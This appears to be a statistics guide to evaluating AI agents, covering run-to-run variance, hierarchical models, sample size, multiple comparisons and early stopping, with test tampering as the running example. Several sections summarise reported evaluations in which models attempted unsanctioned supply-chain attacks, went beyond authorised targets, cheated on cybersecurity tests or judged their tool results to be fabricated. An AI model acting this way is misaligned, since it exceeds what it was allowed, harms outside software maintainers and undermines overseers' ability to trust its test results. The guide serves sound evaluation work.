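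The first few repetitions reduce the variance most. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes ρ one third. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

All this applies to predictions about new tasks. If the evaluator cares only about these 40 tasks, σb² drops out and the standard error for 400 runs is about 1.3 points, lower than if the runs were assumed to be independent. NIST likewise found that the simple formula, which divides the standard deviation of question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide when estimating accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

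Miller advises against reducing σw² by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance stays the same, but all of it is now between questions, where more runs can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change what the evaluator is measuring. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, one agent's success rate fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0. Its scores still varied between runs at temperature 0 because the software that runs the model isn't fully deterministic.

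### How much runs vary in practice

A ρ of 0.3 is at the low end of what researchers have measured for agents' success. Mustahsan and colleagues found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions require tools and several steps, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests answering questions from several documents. At 0.77, 400 runs in groups of ten provide only about as much information as 50 independent runs. Values for tampering or other rare behaviours may be quite different, so an evaluator should estimate them separately.

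ρ depends on the tasks as well as the agent, so it is a poor test of whether to trust an improvement in accuracy. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a high ρ as a sign of a reliable agent and advise trusting an improvement only if ρ also rises. But an agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has a ρ of zero, even if it is much more accurate than its predecessor.

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 transcripts from SWE-bench Verified by running twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times each on all 500 tasks. Across its ten runs, each combination's best and worst benchmark scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was often around 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two single runs of the same agent differ by 3 points or more about one time in six, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points based on one run each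 could easily be noise.

These results also give a rough value for ρ. DeepSWE-preview, on one of the scaffolds, solved 34.4% of tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. The within-task variance is therefore 500 × 0.015² = 0.11. This is about half the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, so ρ is about 0.5. The same agent solved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. Every pass used the same 500 tasks, so Bjarnason and colleagues' figures leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and running more passes would not reduce that uncertainty.

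Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied the model, instructions, time limit and other settings of agents working on four scientific tasks. Across more than 18,000 transcripts, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was between runs of the same setup. An evaluator who ran each setup once could therefore easily mistake a lucky run for a better setup. The 54% doesn't include differences in whether runs made a genuine attempt.

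Models seem to be less consistent as well as less capable in multi-turn conversations. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them either the full instructions at once or incomplete instructions that a simulated user filled in over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in the multi-turn version. They separated aptitude (performance in the best conversations) from unreliability (the gap between the best and worst conversations). A follow-up paper, *SeDT* (2026), summarises the original results as a 16% fall in aptitude and a 112% rise in unreliability. An evaluator who plans a multi-turn study using the variation from a single-turn test will therefore probably plan too few repetitions.

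### Comparing variants on the same tasks

If both variants attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one variant's rate from the other's on each task and analyse the differences. Miller gives the paired standard error as

SE_paired = √(Var(s_A − s_B)/n) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two variants' scores. With repeated runs, n is the number of tasks and the scores are each variant's task rates. If the tasks themselves come in clusters, the clustered formula can be applied to the differences.

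Subtraction removes whatever a task does to both variants equally. If a task's tests are so badly written that both variants tamper 30 points more often than usual, the extra 30 points cancel. If only A tampers on that task, the difference remains, and including more tasks like it would shift the comparison. The variance of the estimated difference is

(ω² + σ_A²/m + σ_B²/m)/T,

where σ_A² and σ_B² are each variant's variance between runs of the same task, and ω² is the variance across tasks in the true difference between the variants. More runs reduce the σ² terms, but only more tasks reduce the contribution of ω².

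Suppose both variants tamper in about 10% of runs, ρ is 0.3 for each, and their true per-task rates have a correlation of 0.7. With 40 tasks and 10 runs per task, the standard error of the difference is 4.1 percentage points without pairing and 2.7 with it. Doubling the runs per task lowers the paired standard error to 2.4, but no number of runs on these 40 tasks would bring it below 2.0. If the variants' per-task rates are uncorrelated, pairing does not reduce the standard error.

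Miller calls pairing a free reduction in variance. By his formula, a correlation of 0.5 between two variants with equal variances of 1/12 halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12. His own example understates this as a reduction of a third, to 1/9.

### Intervals for small evaluations

The usual confidence interval extends 1.96 of Miller's standard errors on either side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many evaluations are too small for this approximation to be reliable.

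They tested this on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At each size, they drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets from each. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. When a model gets every question right or wrong, the normal interval shrinks to a point, as it did earlier when a reader found no cases among the unflagged transcripts. In small datasets, clustered and paired normal intervals also contained the true value too rarely, as did intervals from the bootstrap, which can only resample the few results it has.

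For a single rate from independent observations, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to produce a posterior. With a uniform prior, every rate is equally plausible, and after k cases in n transcripts the posterior is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). For no cases in 20 transcripts, the middle 95% of the posterior has an upper limit of 16%, the same as the Wilson interval's. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends this approach to outcomes with more than two grades.

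For clustered data, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. But the test favoured the Bayesian methods, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same distributions they used as priors, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When they generated data from different distributions, Bayesian coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the normal intervals. The Wilson interval has no prior, so its good results do not depend on this match.

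A rough alternative for clustered runs is to put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula. For 40 cases in 400 transcripts, the interval is 7.4% to 13.3% if the runs are independent. With an effective sample size of 108, it is 5.6% to 17.1%.

### A hierarchical model, step by step

A hierarchical model represents runs, tasks and variants in one analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian framework for such models, developed at the AI Security Institute, with accompanying software. The workflow has five steps, which the tampering example can illustrate.

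The evaluator begins by writing down how the data could have arisen. Let y_tv be the number of runs with tampering among variant v's ten runs of task t:

y_tv ~ Binomial(10, θ_tv)

log-odds of θ_tv = μ + variant_v + task_t + (task × variant)_tv.

Here μ sets the overall rate, the variant and task terms raise or lower it, and the last term adjusts it further for each combination of variant and task. Each set of terms comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and its own unknown spread. The evaluator chooses priors for μ and the spreads, then simulates data from them to check that they imply plausible rates.

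In the second step, a computer draws thousands of sets of parameter values from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains, each with 2,000 warm-up draws that are discarded and 2,000 to 4,000 more that are kept. The third step checks whether the chains agree. The R̂ statistic, which compares variation between and within chains, should be close to 1. The software should also report few or no divergences, which are failures of the numerical method. In the fourth step, the evaluator converts the draws into rates for each variant and summarises their differences. If the question requires it, a fifth step compares the model with alternatives by estimating how well each would predict new data. For example, comparing it with a model that has no variant terms tests whether the variants differ on average.

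Because the tasks share a distribution, each task's estimate draws on results from the others. This is called partial pooling. A simpler model that gives each task a rate from a beta distribution shows how it works. If the overall rate is 10% and ρ is 0.3, the estimate for a task with m runs gives its own data a weight of

m/(m + (1 − ρ)/ρ) = m/(m + 2.33)

and gives the overall rate the remaining weight. A task with tampering in 3 of 10 runs gets an estimate of 26%, not 30%. One with tampering in 1 of 2 runs gets 28%, not 50%, because two runs are weak evidence. A task with no tampering in ten runs gets 1.9%, not zero. Variants share information in the same way, but with only two variants the data say very little about how much variants differ in general, so the prior on that spread matters a lot.

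The assumed distribution of task success rates also needs to fit the data. Luettgau and colleagues ran several models on 165 GAIA tasks, usually ten times per task, and found that models mostly either passed a task on every run or failed it on every run. An ordinary binomial model that gives similar tasks the same success rate cannot reproduce this pattern, so they used a beta-binomial model, which allows extra variation in the rate from task to task.

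A hierarchical model may also estimate a different quantity from a simple average. In their data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The simple average over all questions is about 78%, but their model estimated overall performance to be midway between the two domains' scores. They describe the simple average as an overestimate, which is true only if coding and reasoning should count equally.

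Their rule for comparing models is unreliable. If the narrower of two models' 95% intervals lies entirely within the wider one, they call the models equivalent. Suppose variant A's interval runs from 9% to 11%, and variant B's, based on very few runs, runs from 2% to 40%. Under this rule, they count as equivalent even though B might tamper four times as often as A. They also require that intervals not overlap before declaring a difference, as *Don't Pass@k* does. This is too strict, because two equally precise, independent estimates would have to differ by 3.9 times the standard error of each estimate, when 2.8 times is enough for significance at the 5% level. The evaluator can avoid both problems by calculating the difference between variants in every posterior draw and reporting an interval for that difference.

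Priors matter most when there are few runs or the behaviour is rare. Luettgau and colleagues' examples use a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the overall log-odds. This puts 95% of the prior probability between rates of 12% and 88%, which may suit a benchmark score but not a tampering rate. If a variant never tampered in 40 independent runs, this prior would give a posterior mean tampering rate of about 7%, compared with 2.4% from a uniform prior on the rate. For rare behaviours, the evaluator should centre the prior on a lower rate or make it much wider, then refit the model with another reasonable prior. If the comparison between variants changes noticeably, the data are too weak to settle it, and the evaluator should report both results.

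## How many runs are needed to detect a difference between variants

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can calculate how many transcripts it needs from the false-positive rate, the power and the smallest difference worth detecting. Choosing that difference means judging which differences would have consequences. For example, if a tampering rate of 10% instead of 5% would change a developer's decision to release variant B, the study needs enough transcripts to distinguish 5% from 10%.

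### The sample-size formula

Suppose the evaluator reads n independent transcripts of each variant, and the true rates are p_A and p_B. The standard error of the measured difference is

SE = √([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/n).

At the 5% level, the result is significant if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured differences scatter around the true difference δ, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. For 80% of studies to reach significance, δ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

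n = 2.80² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/δ².

For rates of 5% and 10%, this is 7.85 × 0.1375/0.0025 = 432 transcripts per variant. Reading all 864 would take 173 million tokens, almost nine times the reading budget in the tampering example. That budget covers 50 full readings per variant, which gives a power of about 16%. Fisher's exact test, which is safer when counts are small, would require about 470 transcripts per variant. A one-sided test of whether B is worse would require about 340, but the evaluator has to choose it before seeing the data.

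If the number of transcripts is fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable difference, which is 2.80 × SE. If A tampers in 5% of its runs, the minimum with 50 transcripts per variant is 19 points, so B would have to tamper in 24% of its runs. With 400 independent transcripts per variant, the minimum is about 5 points. Halving the minimum takes roughly four times as many transcripts.

Detecting a difference takes far more transcripts when the behaviour is rare. To detect a doubling from a small rate p to 2p, the evaluator needs about 23.5/p transcripts per variant, or roughly 2,300 at a rate of 1% and 23,500 at 0.1%. For any small p, that is enough to expect about 24 cases from the better variant and 47 from the worse one.

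A handful of runs can be enough when the difference between variants is very large. If one variant always succeeds and the other always fails, four runs of each give a p-value of 0.03 on Fisher's test. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports a similar split on AISI's Zero Energy test, a simulated company network with hardened defences. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But these runs can't show whether the two Astra models are equally reliable. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs extends down to a 76% success rate, and a model that failed 4 of 12 runs would not differ significantly from one that failed none.

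### Clustered runs and imperfect readers

The figure of 432 assumes independent transcripts and a perfect reader. Runs of the same task resemble each other, which raises the requirement, but giving both variants the same tasks recovers part of the loss because much of the variation between tasks cancels. Miller's version of the formula covers this case. The number of tasks needed is

T = 2.80² × (ω² + σ_A²/m + σ_B²/m)/δ²,

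where, as before, m is the number of runs per task, σ_A² and σ_B² are the between-run variances, and ω² is the between-task variance of the true difference.

The table shows how many runs per variant are needed to distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate with 80% power. The clustered rows assume ten runs per task, an intraclass correlation of 0.3 and, for shared tasks, a correlation of 0.7 between the variants' true task rates. The imperfect reader has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98% for both variants.

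| Design | Perfect reader | Imperfect reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent runs | 432 | 1,440 |
| Ten runs per task, different tasks for each variant | 1,600 | 2,610 |
| Ten runs per task, same tasks for both variants | 740 | 1,750 |

Clustering and reading mistakes each increase the number of runs needed, but the two increases don't simply multiply. If the reader's mistakes are independent of the task, they add noise that doesn't cluster by task, so flags cluster less than the behaviour does. In the tampering example, with 40 shared tasks and ten runs per task, the power is 54% with a perfect reader and 27% with the imperfect one.

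Miller uses the formula to suggest that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. In his example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Correcting his ω² from 1/9 to 1/12, as in the previous section, lowers this to 727. But the example also assumes that a model's score on a question never varies between runs. With one pass-or-fail run per question and the between-run variance he uses elsewhere, the requirement rises to about 3,600. Repeated runs reduce this noise. In his example with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but further runs can't lower it below 6.6.

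The variances have to come from earlier data with several runs per task. If the tasks come in clusters, Miller recommends estimating the variances from whole clusters, since a sample of single tasks would not show the correlation within clusters.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Long runs can be expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, and 42.6 hours and $429 for a GPT-6 Astra run. At those prices, 432 runs of each would cost about $258,000, excluding the cost of reading the transcripts.

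If both variants attempt the same tasks, the total cost is

C = T × [c_task + m × (c_A + c_B)],

where c_task is the cost of preparing a task, and c_A and c_B are the costs of producing and reading one run of each variant. The number of runs per task that gives the smallest standard error for a given budget is

m = √[c_task/(c_A + c_B) × (σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω²].

Expensive tasks and noisy runs favour repetition, while large differences between tasks favour more tasks.

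Suppose the budget is $20,000, each task costs $100 to prepare, and each run costs $5 to produce and another $5 to read in full. With the variances from the previous table, the formula gives about six runs per task. If each task cost $1,000 to prepare, it would give about 19. The next table compares some ways of spending the $20,000 to distinguish 5% from 10%, assuming that the reader recognises every event it sees. Reading only part of a transcript costs proportionately less, and its effect depends on how many short events an affected run contains.

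| Runs per task, each variant | Share of transcript read | Tasks | Power, one event per affected run | Power, five scattered events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | all | 166 | 49% | 49% |
| 5 | all | 100 | 79% | 79% |
| 10 | all | 66 | 76% | 76% |
| 20 | all | 40 | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | half | 114 | 57% | 83% |
| 5 | a quarter | 123 | 35% | 77% |

Any number of runs from five to ten gives nearly the same power. The amount of reading matters more. Reading only half of each transcript frees enough money for 14 more tasks, but if the agent tampers only once per affected run, the reader misses half the cases and power falls from 79% to 57%. If the agent tampers five times at scattered points, reading half the transcript catches 97% of affected runs, and the money is better spent on more tasks. This holds only if both variants repeat the behaviour about equally often. Otherwise, partial reading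 catches a larger share of affected runs in one variant, which can make the variants look different even when their true rates are equal.

The variants don't need equal numbers of runs either. If their runs are equally variable, the best ratio of runs is the square root of the inverse cost ratio. At the Zero Energy prices, GPT-6.2 Astra should get √(429/168) ≈ 1.6 times as many runs as GPT-6 Astra.

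### Simulating a design that no formula covers

The formulas stop being practical when transcripts differ in length, events come in bursts, and a scanner decides which transcripts people read. The evaluator can then estimate power by simulating the whole study many times:

1. Draw a true rate for each task and variant, with the spread between tasks and the correlation between variants that earlier data suggest. Set the average difference to the smallest one worth detecting.
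2. Generate the planned runs for each task. Give each run a length, decide at random whether it contains the behaviour, and place the events within it.
3. Apply the reading plan, including the choice of transcripts, the windows within them and any token limit.
4. Add the reader's mistakes by removing some true detections and inserting some false ones, at rates that may differ between variants.
5. Analyse the simulated labels exactly as planned for the real ones, with the same weights, corrections and significance test.
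6. Repeat all this 2,000 times and count the share of simulated studies that detect the difference. This share is the power, and with 2,000 repetitions a figure near 80% is accurate to about two points.

The evaluator should then set the true difference to zero, leave everything else unchanged and run the simulation again. About 5% of the simulated studies should now find a significant difference. A much higher share means the design itself produces false differences. In the earlier example of a fixed 25,000-token window, the reader reported 5% for one variant and 2% for the other only because their transcripts differed in length. With 400 independent runs per variant, about 64% of such studies would find a significant difference that doesn't exist.

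The inputs are guesses, so it's worth trying several values, especially for the correlation within tasks and the reader's accuracy. A design that reaches 80% power only under the most favourable guesses is too small.

### AISI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

A published comparison illustrates these calculations for a large difference. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available. They measured how often a model tried to plant malicious code in software outside the challenge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the rates, to one decimal place, as 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

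Souly and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. They set aside the ten in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and used the other 90 to measure behaviour more broadly. Those 90 scenarios imply about 450 runs per model, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of runs out of exactly 450, so the final counts probably differed slightly. A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports 300 runs of Astra and 500 of Sol over 100 scenarios, with rates of 32% and 7%.

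The uncertainty about the September counts hardly matters. Detecting a gap of 22.9 points with 80% power takes about 40 independent runs per model. With 450 independent runs each, the standard error is 2.4 points. In the worst case, all five runs of a scenario have the same outcome, which leaves 90 independent observations per model. The standard error is then 5.4 points, and the 95% interval for the difference is still 12 to 34 points. Even one run per scenario would have given about 99% power.

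The same design would be much less useful for detecting a small difference. Starting from Sol's 6.3%, the smallest difference it could detect is about 5 percentage points if the runs are independent and 14 in the worst case. Many published differences are that small. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Under the same assumptions as before, detecting a true difference of that size would take about 620 runs per model if the runs are independent, or about 1,030 if they are in groups of ten on shared tasks.

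Clustering also matters more in a smaller experiment that Souly and colleagues ran on the ten scenarios they had set aside. Adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" cut Astra's attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This drop of 44 points would be 5.4 standard errors if the runs were independent, but only about 2.4 if every run of a scenario had the same outcome. The drop is probably real, but ten scenarios chosen for their high rates are weak evidence about how large it would be in other scenarios.

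More runs would not show why Astra attacked more often. In 89% of the follow-up runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. If a model attacks more readily when it believes the targets are simulated, that belief may account for part of the gap, and a larger sample would not separate its effect from other causes. The choice of test can even reverse the models' ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Unless OpenAI used only a few runs, chance can't explain such a gap. The two tests presumably elicit different behaviour, and an evaluator can't use a power calculation to decide which test matters.

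### Comparing many variants

With 10 variants there are 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairwise comparisons. If none of the variants differ, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, so there will be 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 false positives on average. The chance of at least one is about 63%, lower than the 90% it would be if the comparisons were independent, because each variant appears in nine of them. Measuring several behaviours multiplies the number of comparisons.

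A family-wise correction limits the chance of any false positive across all the comparisons to 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which for 45 comparisons gives 0.05/45 = 0.0011. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except when planning.

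A false-discovery correction instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/45, and declares the k smallest significant. Suppose the smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0020 and 0.0041, and the rest are above 0.06. Two differences are significant under Bonferroni and Holm, and all four are under Benjamini–Hochberg. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation. Comparisons that share variants do not strictly meet this requirement, but the method usually works well for them in practice.

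Family-wise control is appropriate for a public claim that one model misbehaves more than another, because even one false positive would be serious. A developer screening training checkpoints for closer study can tolerate a few wasted follow-ups, so false-discovery control is a better fit.

Stricter thresholds require more data. At the Bonferroni threshold for 45 pairs, telling 5% from 10% takes about 930 independent transcripts per variant instead of 432. If the evaluator only needs to compare nine new variants with one baseline, the threshold is corrected for nine comparisons and the requirement falls to about 720. Deciding in advance which comparisons matter therefore takes fewer transcripts than correcting for all of them.

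Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes 28 pairs and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0018.

| Model | Runs | Attempted to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

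If the runs are independent, 21 of the 28 pairs pass the threshold. Thirteen of those, all involving Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, would pass even if the runs of each scenario always had the same outcome. The other eight compare Opus 4.8 or Sol with the four lowest models, and whether they pass depends on how similar the outcomes are across runs of the same scenario. The remaining seven pairs don't pass in either case, so the data don't show how the four lowest models rank against each other, or whether Opus 4.8 ranks above Sol. Opus 4.8 also reached its context limit in 153 of its 200 runs before the evaluation was due to end, so its true rate may be higher than 8%. More runs with the same limit would not correct that.

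### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A study with low power is likely to miss a real difference, and it exaggerates the differences it does find. With 50 transcripts per variant and true rates of 5% and 10%, the standard error is 5.2 points. A measured difference must exceed 1.96 × 5.2 = 10.3 points to be significant, so every significant difference is at least twice the true difference of 5 points. Significant differences average about 13 points, or 2.6 times the true difference, and about 1% of them are in the wrong direction. At 80% power, significant differences are only about 12% too large on average.

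The exaggeration comes from selecting results by their significance, so an evaluator can avoid it by reporting every comparison with its interval. Selecting the largest gap among 45 pairs has a similar effect, because part of the largest measured gap is probably due to luck.

An exaggerated result can also make the next study too small. Suppose the evaluator sees the significant gap of 13 points and plans a follow-up to distinguish 5% from 18%. The formula gives 91 transcripts per variant, but at the true rates of 5% and 10%, that follow-up has a power of only 25%. It will probably find no significant difference, and the evaluator may then conclude that the first result was a false alarm, even though B tampers twice as often as A. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by planning around the smallest difference that would matter, rather than the one a pilot study found.

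## Stopping early when the estimate is precise enough

A sample size planned in advance depends on guesses about the rates. The plan of 432 transcripts per variant assumes that variant A tampers in 5% of its runs and variant B in 10%. If B's rate turns out to be 25%, about 46 transcripts per variant would be enough to tell them apart. Checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are clear could avoid collecting the extra transcripts, but ordinary significance tests and confidence intervals assume that the results did not influence when the evaluator stopped.

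### Why repeated testing produces false positives

Suppose two variants are identical, and the evaluator tests for a difference after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969) that this gives a false positive about 14% of the time, almost three times the nominal 5%. The rate would be 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% if the five tests used separate data, but it is lower because each test after the first reuses the earlier data.

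Checking more often makes a false claim more likely. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated 2,000 evaluations of poker agents whose true average winnings were zero. The simulation checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th. In 61% of the evaluations, the interval excluded zero at some point, and half of these false claims appeared by the 59th hand.

### Group-sequential limits

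One remedy, common in clinical trials, is to fix the number of looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. Pocock's method uses the same threshold every time. With five looks, the measured difference must exceed 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds start at 4.56 standard errors and fall to 2.04 at the fifth look. Both methods keep the overall chance of a false positive across the five looks at 5%.

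Allowing a test to stop early requires a larger maximum sample. To distinguish 5% from 10% with 80% power, Pocock's method may need up to 531 independent transcripts per variant, instead of the 432 needed without early stopping. If the difference is real, the test stops after about 345 per variant on average, but if there is no difference, it usually runs to the maximum. O'Brien and Fleming's method needs at most 444, so it is the better choice when many comparisons are likely to show no difference. If runs cluster by task, each batch should contain all the runs for each task it includes, and the standard error should be clustered by task.

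In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to existing results from 206 vision-language models on a benchmark of 14,400 examples. Stopping when the interval for a model's score reached ±2.5 points made 80% of the examples unnecessary. They also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the examples, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) also warn that models with close scores may require almost the full benchmark.

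Arviv and colleagues' method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, but their sequential test could use more examples, up to all 14,400. Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for comparing many pairs. Sequential limits control the errors from repeated looks at one comparison, so an evaluator who ranks many models also needs a multiple-comparison correction.

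Arviv and colleagues also stopped comparisons early, either when the difference was significant or when a worthwhile improvement had become unlikely, which statisticians call stopping for futility. When a new model had to beat the old one by at least 2 points, using both rules took 63% of the examples on average. In another test, they dropped each model as soon as it was clearly scoring below 60 and measured the rest to within ±2 points. This took 30% of the examples, compared with 50% when they measured every model to that precision.

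### Confidence sequences

Group-sequential limits are valid only at the planned looks. A confidence sequence provides an interval after every transcript, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any point and for any reason, including running out of money, or continue past the planned end, without invalidating the interval.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe a way to build one by betting against each possible value. To test whether a variant's tampering rate could be 5%, start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 2 for every transcript with tampering and by 0.947 for every clean one. If the true rate is 5%, the stake does not grow on average, because

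0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1.

By Ville's inequality, a stake like this has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. If it reaches 20, the evaluator rules out a true rate of 5%. When the true rate is 10%, this takes about 160 independent transcripts on average. The evaluator repeats the calculation for every possible rate, and the rates that are not ruled out form the confidence interval. The multipliers can depend on earlier transcripts but not on the one about to be read.

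Hsu and Shekhar also tried using earlier models' results to choose the most informative question next, but plain random sampling sometimes did better. If a selection rule makes some questions very unlikely, the bets have to be small to stay valid, and evidence builds up slowly.

Li and colleagues combined confidence sequences with a method for removing luck from poker results. Whenever the dealer deals a card or the agent chooses at random, the method compares the estimated value of what happened with the average over everything that could have happened. It then subtracts the difference from the agent's winnings. The correction averages to zero even if the value estimates are poor, provided the probabilities are known and the estimates come only from earlier hands.

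Across 71,439 hands played by 15 agent configurations, the correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Without it, estimating winnings to within one big blind, the game's standard betting unit, took a median of 74 times as many hands. However, the 74-fold figure comes from an approximate confidence sequence that is valid only for long samples. On the corrected data, the sequence's error rate was 12.4% instead of 5%.

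With an exact confidence sequence, the median saving was only a factor of 1.37. The exact method needs a limit B on the possible winnings or losses per hand, and after t hands its interval extends at least

4B × ln(2/0.05)/t

on either side of the estimate. With B at 200 big blinds, it takes at least 2,951 hands to reach ±1, however small the variance. Even the factor of 1.37 has no exact guarantee, because the limit of 200 holds for the raw winnings and Li and colleagues did not prove it for the corrected ones. The "74× cheaper" and "certified" in the paper's title therefore describe different intervals. They did prove a limit for Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game.

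The range is less of a problem for tampering, where each label is 0 or 1. The same formula gives a minimum of 148 transcripts for ±5 points, while an ordinary interval needs 138 when the tampering rate is 10%. The luck correction is harder to apply to coding tasks, where nobody knows the odds of every event. Comparing variants on the same tasks, or adjusting human labels with a scanner's labels, is a more practical way to reduce variance.

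### How optstop decides when to stop

AISI's open-source package optstop uses a Bayesian approach and stops sampling when the estimate is precise enough, whether or not it shows a difference. Pilditch (2026) points out in *Knowing When to Stop* that a Bayesian posterior depends only on the data and the prior, so the reason for stopping doesn't change it. The resulting interval is valid if the model and prior are right. Unlike a confidence sequence, however, a 95% Bayesian interval is not guaranteed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

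The evaluator divides the evaluation into groupings, usually one for each combination of model and benchmark. Within a grouping, optstop can stop repeating a particular task or stop the whole grouping, with a separate precision threshold for each. With a threshold of 0.05, sampling stops when the 97% interval is less than 5 points wide, or about ±2.5 points. For the grouping, the interval comes from a hierarchical model.

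The stabilisation rule is a fallback for when this target would take too many runs. It fits a line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the line is nearly flat and not getting steeper. A flat line shows only that each additional run adds little, so AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a 2026 introduction to the package, overstates the case when it says that more data would reveal nothing. Going from 400 to 440 independent runs narrows an interval by just 5%, even if the interval is still far too wide to be useful. An evaluator should therefore check which rule ended the sampling.

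Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings and ran each task ten times. Eight settings had 200 tasks, or 2,000 runs each, and one had 198 tasks. Pilditch completed all the runs while the software recorded when it would have stopped. The table shows the share of runs that stopping early would have saved.

| Type of score | Low performance | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass or fail | 84% | 59% | 77% |
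| Rubric from 0 to 10 | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| Continuous | 97% | 93% | 95% |

Stopping early saves less with pass-or-fail scores because each result contains less information, and results vary most when the pass rate is near 50%. The early scores differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Pilditch also pooled the nine settings and found an average difference of only 0.03 points, but this figure is less informative because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

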